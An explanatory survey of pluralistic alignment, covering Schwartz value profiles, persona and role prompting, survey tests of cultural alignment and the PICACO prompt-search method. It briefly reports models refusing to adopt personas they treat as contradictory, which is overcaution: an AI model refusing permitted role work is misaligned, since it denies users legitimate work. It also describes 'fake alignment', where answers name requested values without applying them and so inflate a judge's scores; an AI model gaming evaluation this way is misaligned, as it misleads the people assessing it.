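# Prompting and fine-tuning language models to reflect diverse human values: how each works and where each fails

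## Values, value profiles and the two ways of setting them

Pluralistic alignment aims to make a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it a piece at a time) able to reflect the differing values of people or groups. Alignment in general tries to make such systems work in keeping with human intentions and values, and most of it has concentrated on values that nearly everyone shares, such as helpfulness and honesty. This focus misses many disagreements, because people who hold the same values can rank them differently and reach opposite conclusions.

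*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes two people who disagree about whether to ban cosmetic surgery for minors, although both weigh self-direction, benevolence and security. One opposes a ban because minors should learn to make choices about their own bodies, and trusting them builds self-worth. The other supports a ban because it protects minors from irreversible harm. They share the same three values but rank them differently. A model that gives both people the same answer suits at most one of them, and a compromise may suit neither. To serve both, the model needs some information about how each person ranks the values, and its answer has to change with the ranking.

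### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position*, a roadmap for the field by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three of the things that "reflecting different values" can mean. Later surveys, such as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still use this division.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They write W(x) for the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, and call a model M Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), whether it lists the answers or combines them in one text. On cosmetic surgery, such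 a model would present the case for a ban, the case against, and presumably some positions in between. However, someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of answers in a population. If 70% of a population favours a ban, the model should favour it in about 70% of its answers. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It suits advice less well, because the model would express a common but harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Matching the whole population can also hide large errors about groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The model's overall rate is still 50%, the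 same as the population's, but it misrepresents both groups.

Steerable pluralism means taking on one requested perspective. Given a question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, the model's answer M(x, a) should faithfully reflect a. This matters in practice because many models lean, without any steering, towards views that Sorensen and colleagues describe as male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. A model that cannot be steered away from those views is of little use to people who do not share them. One risk is stereotyping, where a broad label hides the differences among the people it describes. It is also difficult to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to take on.

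The word "faithfully" matters a lot in that definition. A model may change its answer a great deal when the prompt mentions a group and still not resemble the group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure steering as a difference of two distances:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

Here P_H is the distribution of answers the people in question actually give, P₀ is the model's default distribution, P_s is its distribution under steering, and D is any measure of the gap between two distributions. Only a positive Δ shows that steering brought the model closer to the people. For a request such as "put security first", no survey supplies P_H, so the check has to compare the priorities expressed in the answer with those the user requested.

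Most of what follows concerns the steerable kind. Wu and Bodhwani's survey includes 29 papers that stated both a goal and a human group to measure it against. It places these papers on a grid, some more than once, for a total of 38 placements: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Work that starts from values rather than a named population often falls outside the grid, so the count of 16 probably understates the interest in steering.

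### Ten basic values

Steering a language model by values requires a list of them. The usual choice is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives.

| Value | What a person who holds it aims at | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
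| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | A safe and stable society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms | Conservation |
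| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbours have similar motivations and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is compatible with power, since personal success tends to strengthen one's social position, but it can conflict with benevolence, since pursuing one's own success is likely to hinder helping others. Tradition sits beside conformity and opposes stimulation. Across the circle, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. In a later article, Schwartz (2022) also names power against universalism, and tradition against hedonism, as conflicts that people meet nearly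 everywhere.

Values can help steer a model's opinions only if values and opinions are related. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and were asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who prioritized conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree. These are correlations across a population, so a value profile is informative about a person's likely opinion, but two people with the same profile can easily differ.

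Schwartz's overview supports the circle with samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the list might be missing, and no eleventh value emerged. However, Schwartz and his collaborators expanded the model to 19 narrower values in 2012, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the results of validation studies in Chinese samples as inconsistent.

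Researchers obtain a person's scores with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each item describes someone in a sentence or two and asks the respondent how alike they are, rather than asking for a rating of "power" or "universalism" in the abstract. One portrait for power in R Documentation's *Portrait Value Questionnaire* describes a man who thinks it is important to be rich and to own expensive things. Answers run from 1, "not at all like me", to 6, "very much like me". That version has 40 portraits, while the European Social Survey uses a shorter one with 21. GESIS, the German social science institute, explains that researchers use the survey's version to infer a respondent's values from the people the respondent claims to resemble. The short version gives little information about any one person. *Beyond stone and timber*, a heritage study that used it in Hungary, lists two portraits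 for power and three for universalism.

### Writing values as a profile

A value profile is a list of values with a priority score for each. Guo and colleagues write it as

v = [(v₁, s₁), (v₂, s₂), …, (v_d, s_d)]

where each vᵢ is a value, each sᵢ is a whole number from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), and d is the number of values. "Security 5, Universalism 4" is a short profile. The same content in prose ("she puts safety first, though she cares about people everywhere") is a text value profile.

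Ten values at five levels give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible profiles. Guo and colleagues tested fifteen profiles of the Schwartz values, ten from national surveys and five from clusters of more than 50,000 individual respondents. The full count somewhat overstates the difficulty because it includes profiles that rank no value above another, such as a 3 for every value. A single question also usually involves only some of the ten values, so Guo and colleagues use at most five at a time, which leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 settings for a given five. People are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the possible profiles. If the circle is right, few people should score 5 on both Power and Universalism. Such a person may still exist and use a language model, but no practical training set will contain many examples of answers written for them.

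Turning survey results into profiles also loses information. The survey scores are real numbers between 1 and 6, and Guo and colleagues round them down to whole numbers. A country with 4.9 for security and 4.1 for tradition gets a 4 for both, so the profile no longer shows that security scored higher, while scores of 4.1 and 3.9 end up a full point apart. A national profile is also an average, so it may describe few of the country's citizens.

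### Prompting and fine-tuning

The two common ways to give a model a value profile are prompting and fine-tuning. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to continue a text in a given way. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to follow instructions and is the kind most people use in chat products.

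Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. Users or developers put the values they want in the prompt, the text given to the model before it responds. They can express these values as a role ("answer as someone from South Korea"), a list of scores, or a text value profile. In the next prompt, they can specify entirely different values without retraining the model.

Fine-tuning, or tuning for short, changes a model's weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with sample answers, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. If every answer in the data expresses the values of one country, the result is a model tuned to that country's values. If each question also comes with a value profile, and the answers vary with the profile, the model can learn to use profiles as an input, which combines tuning with prompting.

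Preference training starts from comparisons instead of model answers. People see two answers to the same question and choose one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the developer first uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a number. In the standard form, if r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two answers, the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer A is

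1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training adjusts r until these estimates fit the choices people made. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim and no separate reward model. It works on the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the point of comparison. In both methods, choices pooled from many people push the model towards something like an average preference.

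Prompting and tuning can each serve more than one kind of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a single small model to present several perspectives, while other researchers prompt a model for the views of different demographic groups and then combine its predictions to match a population. The two methods need different checks. Wu and Bodhwani ask whether the text added to a prompt brings the answers closer to those of the people it describes, and whether what a tuned model learned carries over to questions and groups outside the training data.

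### Value complexity and value steerability

Guo and colleagues, whose paper named the two problems and proposed a method called COUPLE to deal with them, describe the difficulties as follows.

Value complexity is the problem that values depend on one another and differ in priority, so they can't be handled one at a time. Current methods reportedly often treat the values in a profile as independent and equally important. The simplest example is an instruction to answer "with the value of fairness", which doesn't specify which values should take priority over fairness.

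Value steerability is the problem of making a model's answers follow small differences between value profiles, including rare ones. Prompting is too imprecise for this. A prompted model's answers reflect that security matters, but not that it matters at level 4 rather than 5. Fine-tuning lacks data, because most possible profiles have few or no training examples, and the model generalises poorly to those profiles.

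The problems overlap, but each can occur without the other. A profile with only one value involves no trade-off, but moving an answer from Security 3 to Security 4 without overshooting still tests steerability. Even if a model could hit any score on any single value, it would be unclear what a good answer looks like when the request is for Achievement 5 and Benevolence 5 on a question where the two conflict.

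### Measuring the fit

A model's verdict on a question isn't enough to show whether it reflects a profile, because models, like people, can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisational decisions, found that in one domain, models that scored very differently on following an organisation's decision process had similarly accurate outputs. Guo and colleagues therefore score the values that an answer expresses. A second language model, called an LLM judge, rates each value from 1 to 5: 1 if the answer contradicts the value, 2 if the value is absent, 3 if the answer mentions it without giving it weight, 4 if it helps shape the answer, and 5 if it is central.

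This scale does not quite match the one for profiles. A person with Power 1 finds power unimportant, so a natural answer for that person would leave power out. The judge would score that answer 2. A score of 1 requires an argument against power, and opposing power is different from finding it unimportant.

With scores in hand there are two measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the wanted scores sᵢ and the expressed scores sᵢ′:

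error = (|s₁ − s₁′| + … + |s_d − s_d′|) / d

The rank correlation (Spearman's) measures how well the order of priorities is kept. It compares each value's rank in the profile with its rank in the answer:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (d(d² − 1))

It is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when the order is reversed.

Suppose the target profile is Security 5, Universalism 4 and Self-direction 2, and the question is whether to expand public surveillance. The table gives three possible answers.

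| Expressed scores (Security, Universalism, Self-direction) | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.33 | undefined |

Judging an answer requires measuring both error and order. The answer with 3, 2, 1 has the right order but hardly any conviction. It mentions safety in passing, leaves universalism out and argues against self-direction. The answer with 4, 5, 2 has much lower error but reverses the top two values. It makes concern for all people central and uses safety only to support it, which could easily turn a yes into a no on this question. Someone who looked only at error would choose this answer over 3, 2, 1, and someone who looked only at order would do the opposite. The answer with 3, 3, 3 mentions every value and ranks none, yet has lower error than 3, 2, 1, so a model can lower its error by giving bland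 answers.

Neither is very robust with so few values. With three values and no ties, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so it means little unless it is averaged over many questions. The formula also assumes that no two values share a score, but ties are usual here. Of the 3,125 ways to score five values, only 120, under 4%, give every value a different score. Results therefore depend on how researchers treat ties.

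On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean error cannot exceed 4, but Guo and colleagues report 5.491 for an unsteered model on one of their group profiles, and several other entries are above 4. The formula as printed cannot produce these numbers, so the published errors are safer for comparing methods than for judging how far an answer is from its target.

The judge also makes errors. Guo and colleagues report that it gave the same score as human raters over 80% of the time and came within one point over 95% of the time. If 15% of its scores are off by one point and 5% by two, it differs from human raters by 0.25 points on average (0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2). That is small compared with an error of 1.67, but not when the aim is to tell a 4 from a 5. A reported error of 0.2 is probably about as close to perfect as this judge can measure.

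## Describing a person or a group in the prompt

A prompt can describe someone by a demographic or national role, by a text profile of their values, or by examples of their past judgments. The table gives a short prompt of each kind for the same invented man, a conservative Texan who cares a great deal about nature. The model must then answer, as him, whether the state should buy private land for a nature reserve.

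| Description | Prompt | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Answer as a 58-year-old, politically conservative man from rural Texas." | What such men usually think about the question, and how typical he is of them |
| Text value profile | "Answer as someone who cares most about protecting nature. He also respects tradition and dislikes government interference." | What each value implies for this question |
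| Past judgments | "This man supports a ban on drilling near rivers, opposes a higher fuel tax and supports stricter hunting limits. Answer as he would." | Which values explain his judgments, and what they imply for this question |

The role will probably lead the model to answer no, since nothing in it shows that he is an exception among conservatives. The text value profile makes a yes more likely. The past judgments do too, but less clearly, because they would also fit a man who likes fishing and hates paying tax. Three judgments are too few to tell which explanation is right, but thirty might be enough.

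### How much each description reveals

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how well each description predicts a person's judgments. Their value profiles are free prose, without a fixed list of values or scores. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a rater's judgments and describes the values that might explain them. Another model, the decoder, reads this description and predicts how the same rater will judge other questions. The researchers prompted the encoder without training it. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. For comparison, they also trained decoders that received the rater's demographics, raw examples of the rater's judgments, or nothing about the rater.

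For each judgment, the decoder assigns a probability p to the answer the rater actually chose, and its loss is −log p. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

Suppose the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80 when the decoder receives the examples, and to 0.85 when it receives a profile written from them instead. The examples reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the information.

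The study used six datasets.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions on US public opinion | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Whether a chatbot conversation is toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether a text is hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| Prism | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
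| Habermas | Survey questions on UK public opinion | 259 | 3,100 |

Results for the two smallest datasets were noisy, so the main findings come from the other four. Past judgments were the most informative description. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the information in those judgments on all four datasets, while profiles from smaller encoders did worse and gave no significant improvement on DICES. Demographics added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts political opinions well. Giving the decoder both a profile and demographics generally worked best.

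The 70% is a share of the information the examples gave about a rater, which may be only a small part of what determines that rater's judgments. One of the four datasets, ValuePrism, has no individual human raters, so Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater. The decoder was also trained to read these profiles, unlike a chat model given one in its prompt.

A larger gap is that nearly all the tests used multiple-choice judgments. In the one test on free text, the decoder had to predict the reasons that people in the Habermas dataset wrote for their opinions, and neither profiles nor demographics helped significantly. This result is weak evidence because the dataset is very small and raw examples also show a person's writing style. Still, the 70% figure may not hold for written answers.

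The profiles seem to affect the predictions through their meaning. When shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers chose the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most, so this tests only large differences in values.

An encoder's profile of someone is still a guess, as the Texan's fishing shows. A person can read a text value profile and correct it, which is much harder with a list of past ratings. Some people may object to a system inferring their values at all.

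### Grouping people by values instead of demographics

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort raters into groups. They took 100 profiles and had the decoder predict the raters' judgments from each one. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater was assigned to the best-fitting profile in the set. A new rater joins the group whose profile best predicts that rater's known judgments.

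These clusters predicted judgments better than the best demographic grouping, even when there were no more clusters than demographic groups. Two clusters beat grouping by country on DICES, and four beat grouping by ideology on OpinionQA and by religiosity on Hatespeech-Kumar. Sorensen's 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, calls the clusters "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the method assigns a new rater to a cluster using the rater's own judgments, information that demographic groupings don't use.

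The number of groups people fall into seems to depend on the subject. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight did about as well as giving everyone an individual profile. On the other two large datasets, clusters kept much less. The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives, although the encoder had no data on anyone's politics. The DICES clusters differed mostly in how easily people take offence. They cut across every demographic group, so a role prompt would have missed this difference.

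### People who are unusual for their group

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) used US surveys by the Pew Research Center to calculate that 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They then tested whether language models can express the views of such people.

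Each persona, the character a model is asked to play, combined a group with a stance on an issue. A persona was incongruous if people in the group are less likely than others to hold the stance, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. The groups were liberals and conservatives, men and women, and Black and white people, with twenty stances for each pair. Seven models wrote 105,000 statements, and GPT-4 judged whether each one supported the requested stance or its opposite. GPT-4's judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

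On average, the models expressed the requested stance 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas. The gap was largest for politics (92.5% for congruous personas against 75.9% for incongruous ones) and smaller for race (89.1% against 81.2%) and gender (82.8% against 78.1%). GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most steerable of the seven, had almost no gap on race or gender but fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics. This was an easy test because the prompt stated the stance, which a model has to infer from an ordinary role prompt.

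The more steerable models also produced less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between statements for the same persona, where 0 means identical. The average was 0.186 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.535 for Tulu 2 70B, an open model with only supervised fine-tuning.

All seven models are now old, but similar problems appear in later work. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) trained models specifically for personas like these, and reports that these models still often turn a person with conflicting views into one with consistent views. It suggests that the training may penalise contradiction too heavily, and that the data contain too many ideologically typical people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes some models refusing to adopt personas that they treat as contradictory.

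For more recent models, *MatrAIx* (2026) reports how often a model's behaviour fitted an attribute of its assigned persona. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 79.2% of 400 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 12 points higher. Opus 4.8 also judged the trials, which may have raised its own score. These overall rates don't separate typical from unusual combinations of attributes, so they can't show whether the gap that Liu and colleagues found has closed.

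### Flattened and misportrayed groups

A role prompt may produce an outsider's idea of a group, even when the person described is typical of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024), with 3,200 participants and 16 US identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, they collected free-text answers from members of the group and from outsiders imitating a member. They then checked which set the answers of four models from 2023 resembled more, using six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question.

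When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The effect persisted on political questions for non-binary people (32 of 48) and people with impaired vision (27 of 48), but mostly disappeared for white people (15 of 48). When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the role of someone with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues found no such effect on annotation tasks, such as rating whether a message is toxic, because the assigned identity hardly changed the answers.

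They suggest this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer is often someone outside the group describing it. Names may therefore carry better information than labels. Prompts with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" generally produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts with the label "Black man" did, though not for every model. Names helped less for white men and women.

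The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not fix this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 started writing nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than human ones.

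Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the standard training objective, which they say rewards the most likely answer. Their explanation seems incomplete, because a model that met that objective perfectly would reproduce the full spread of human text. Later training may also contribute, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's statements were so uniform in the persona tests. But safety training alone can't explain the flattening, because it also appeared in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

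Later studies find both problems in other settings. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied and contained more words that mark the group as different. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that when models took on national roles, their versions of different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every cultural dimension. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", models that imitate specific people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between individuals and their twins was at most about 0.2.

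*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that adding detail to a persona isn't enough, because a persona treats identity as fixed, while the same person behaves differently in different situations. It also cites a finding that the models most faithful to each individual persona produced the most polarised populations, so a model can apparently get worse at representing the whole group even as it gets better at playing each role.

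### Survey tests of cultural alignment

Much of the evidence on national roles comes from giving models survey questions and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such tests often measure the format of the question. They put 180 questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

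Offering a neutral option can change the conclusion. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, it appeared to value some nationalities above others, as an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" to the scale, it chose that option every time. The forced choices may still reflect a slight leaning that the model expresses only when it can't choose a neutral option. But a leaning that disappears when the model can decline to choose is weak evidence that it has a settled ranking of nationalities.

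Khan and colleagues also tested steering by prompting each model to answer as someone from a particular country. The distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of different countries, so people from another country were a much better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing the role. This ratio leaves out the models' unsteered answers, so it can't show whether the role helped. Averaging may also explain some of the gap. If the human figures are national averages, they will tend to lie close together between the points of the scale, while a single model answer has to land on a point.

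Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, extended this work to twelve models and ten questions from international values surveys. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which means that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, a distance comparable to that between actual countries.

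Instability varied widely between models. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, but the small open model Qwen2.5-3B never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on only one, although Nguyen and Ahmad could not measure its random variation and treat its scores as lower bounds. Still, 25 of 29 rewordings of the question on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed Claude's answer from the one it gave to the reference wording. These changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Whether a model exceeds the threshold also depends on which other models are in the study. If they all agree on a question, σ_culture is small, and even slight noise produces a high ratio.

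One older finding held up, since every model that answered enough questions to appear on the map fell in its "self-expressive" half, which is associated with Western countries, wherever its developer was based. The tests can therefore detect a broad Western leaning but can't place a particular model precisely. All the prompts were in English, so the leaning could partly reflect the language. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), which used three languages and five countries, found that how similar a model looks to people can also depend on whether it is asked to reason before answering and whether its answers are sampled or always the most likely ones.

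Some evidence suggests that models' decisions vary less with the wording of the prompt than their survey answers do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models completed the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and also made decisions in described situations, each with five wordings of the prompt. The standard deviation across wordings was 9.3% of the average for the questionnaire, 2.5% for the decisions, and 1.7% for a task in which the models adopted an assigned value. The wordings differed fairly little, because other language models had produced them by rewriting the prompt to be clearer. Answers that stay stable across wordings can also be consistently wrong about the person they are supposed to represent.

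A model's survey answers are a poor guide to how it writes. Liu and colleagues compared the side a model chose in a survey question with the side it expressed more reliably when writing statements as a persona. The two matched 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. Survey results are therefore limited evidence for or against role prompts.

### Changing only the description

A role prompt may produce a poor answer because the model can't express the values or because of the description it received. The persona tests help to separate these causes. Liu and colleagues also gave the models each political stance without any group, and the models expressed it 91.6% of the time. Adding a group that usually holds the stance made almost no difference, but adding one that usually rejects it reduced the figure to 75.9%, even though the added fact about the person was correct. The stances were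 the same in all three conditions, so the models were clearly able to express them.

Replacing a role with examples also seems to help. When Khan and colleagues replaced their role prompt with an optimised prompt that contained sample human answers, the ratio of distances fell from 6.14 to 1.94, which is still far from the human level. The optimiser could also change the instructions, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. Sorensen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same decoder on each type of description. Profiles predicted people's judgments better than demographics on four of the five datasets that had both. Prompting therefore fails partly because of the description itself, before the model has to combine several values or express any of them at a chosen strength.

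## Asking for several values in one prompt

A prompt can name the desired values instead of leaving the model to infer them from a role or from past judgments. In *PICACO*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that when a prompt names several values, the model often reflects some and neglects others, a problem they call the instruction bottleneck. This is simpler than value complexity, since it can arise even when the values are compatible and equally important.

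### What a plain instruction does

Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of four Schwartz values. Their Confucian set contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and their liberal set contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Three other sets cover four aspects of helpfulness, four aspects of harmlessness, and all eight together. For each set, the models answered 800 questions, and GPT-4o scored how strongly the answers expressed each value, from 1 to 5. For the two Schwartz sets, GPT-4o also scored each answer's relevance to the question from 1 to 5, which gives

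overall score = average value score × relevance / 5

The plain instruction was one sentence that named the four values and told the model to reflect them in every response. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it lowered the overall score on the Confucian set from 3.411 to 3.306. Asking the model to think step by step about the values before answering lowered the score further, to 3.034. The table breaks these scores down. Its last column shows the instruction that PICACO, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, produced for the same model.

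| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Confucian set | No instruction | Plain instruction | Instruction and reasoning | PICACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.145 | 4.290 | 4.305 | 4.475 |
| Conformity | 3.405 | 3.785 | 4.030 | 3.815 |
| Tradition | 2.470 | 2.980 | 3.660 | 3.340 |
| Security | 3.760 | 4.005 | 4.275 | 4.155 |
| Average of the four | 3.445 | 3.765 | 4.068 | 3.946 |
| Relevance | 4.950 | 4.390 | 3.730 | 4.800 |
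| Overall score | 3.411 | 3.306 | 3.034 | 3.788 |

The plain instruction raised the scores for all four values, and reasoning raised them further. The instruction lowered the overall score only because it made the answers less relevant.

The liberal set gives better evidence of neglected values. Under the plain instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.170 for universalism but only 1.870 for hedonism, although the same sentence asked for both. Without any instruction the scores were 4.040 and 1.255, so the instruction barely changed the model's usual priorities. However, hedonism may be hard to express in answers to some questions, and the model might avoid it even when asked for nothing else. Jiang and colleagues give no scores for hedonism requested on its own, which would show how much of the problem comes from asking for four values at once.

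The harm also depends on the model. The plain instruction lowered the Confucian score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 3.288 to 3.164. But it raised the score of Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash from 3.440 to 3.842, the highest of any method with that model on that set.

### Fake alignment

The drop in relevance comes largely from what Jiang and colleagues call fake alignment, where an answer names the requested values without applying them. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to complete a sentence beginning "When my interactions are compassionate". One answer said that they uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and create a harmonious environment. It scored 10, 8, 7 and 9 for the four values, apparently out of ten. Another answer described building connections through kindness and respect, and scored 10, 6, 3 and 6. The first answer scored higher mostly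 because it repeated the request.

The relevance factor is meant to penalise such answers. Answers with thoughts or decisions specific to the question score 5 for relevance, and those that only mention values or discuss them in general terms score 1. Each point below 5 takes away a fifth of the score the answer would get at full relevance, so an answer with perfect value scores and a relevance of 3 scores 3 overall. Jiang and colleagues apply the factor only to the Schwartz sets, because higher scores on the helpfulness and harmlessness sets generally did indicate better answers.

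This correction changes the ranking of methods considerably. The reasoning prompt beats PICACO on average value score in the table above, but after the correction it ranks second to last among the eleven prompting conditions. Mean absolute error and rank correlation have no such correction, so an answer that merely lists the right values in the right order could do well on both if the judge takes the list at face value.

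### How PICACO rewrites the instruction

PICACO automatically searches for a better instruction. Its objective uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the prompts include a request for tradition. An answer carries one bit of information about the request if a reader can always tell from it whether the request was there, and none if the answers look the same either way.

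For K values v₁ to v_K, together called V, and an answer y to a question x, PICACO aims to maximise the total correlation:

TC(V, y | x) = I(v₁; y | x) + … + I(v_K; y | x) − I(V; y | x)

The first terms are the information the answer gives about each value separately, and the last term is the information it gives about all of them jointly. If an answer gives one bit about tradition and a different bit about security, the separate terms add up to 2 and the joint term is 2, so the total correlation is 0. If the same bit covers both values, the separate terms still add up to 2 but the joint term is 1, so the total correlation is 1. As written, the objective rewards answers that express what the values have in common.

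These quantities are too hard to calculate for a language model, so PICACO uses an approximation:

β × [log q(v₁) + … + log q(v_K)] − log r(y) + log r(y₀)

Here q(v_k) is a probability derived from GPT-4o-mini's score for how well the answer reflects value v_k. The logarithms penalize neglecting any one value, so two probabilities of 0.5 give a higher total than 0.9 and 0.1. The number β sets how much the values count relative to the other terms. Because β is the same for every value, the objective can't weight values by the priority scores in a value profile.

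The function r is a penalty for copying:

r(y) = 1 + sim(s, y) − sim(x, y)

where sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For the Schwartz sets, s is a general explanation of the values that the model itself has written. An answer gets a high penalty if it resembles this explanation more than it resembles the question. The last term, log r(y₀), applies the same measure to answers written without the instruction and serves as a baseline.

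The search starts from the plain instruction and 50 questions, and alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds.

1. Improving the answers: the model answers each question using the current instruction and three sample conversations. PICACO adds the answers to a pool and keeps the ten per question that best combine high value scores with little copying. A second pool holds 15 answers per question written without the instruction, which supply the baseline.
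2. Rewriting the instruction: the model sees four earlier instructions, ranked from poor to good, along with three sample conversations, and writes a better one. PICACO collects 15 new instructions this way and estimates how likely each one is to produce the answers in the first pool. The best instruction, old or new, goes into the next round.

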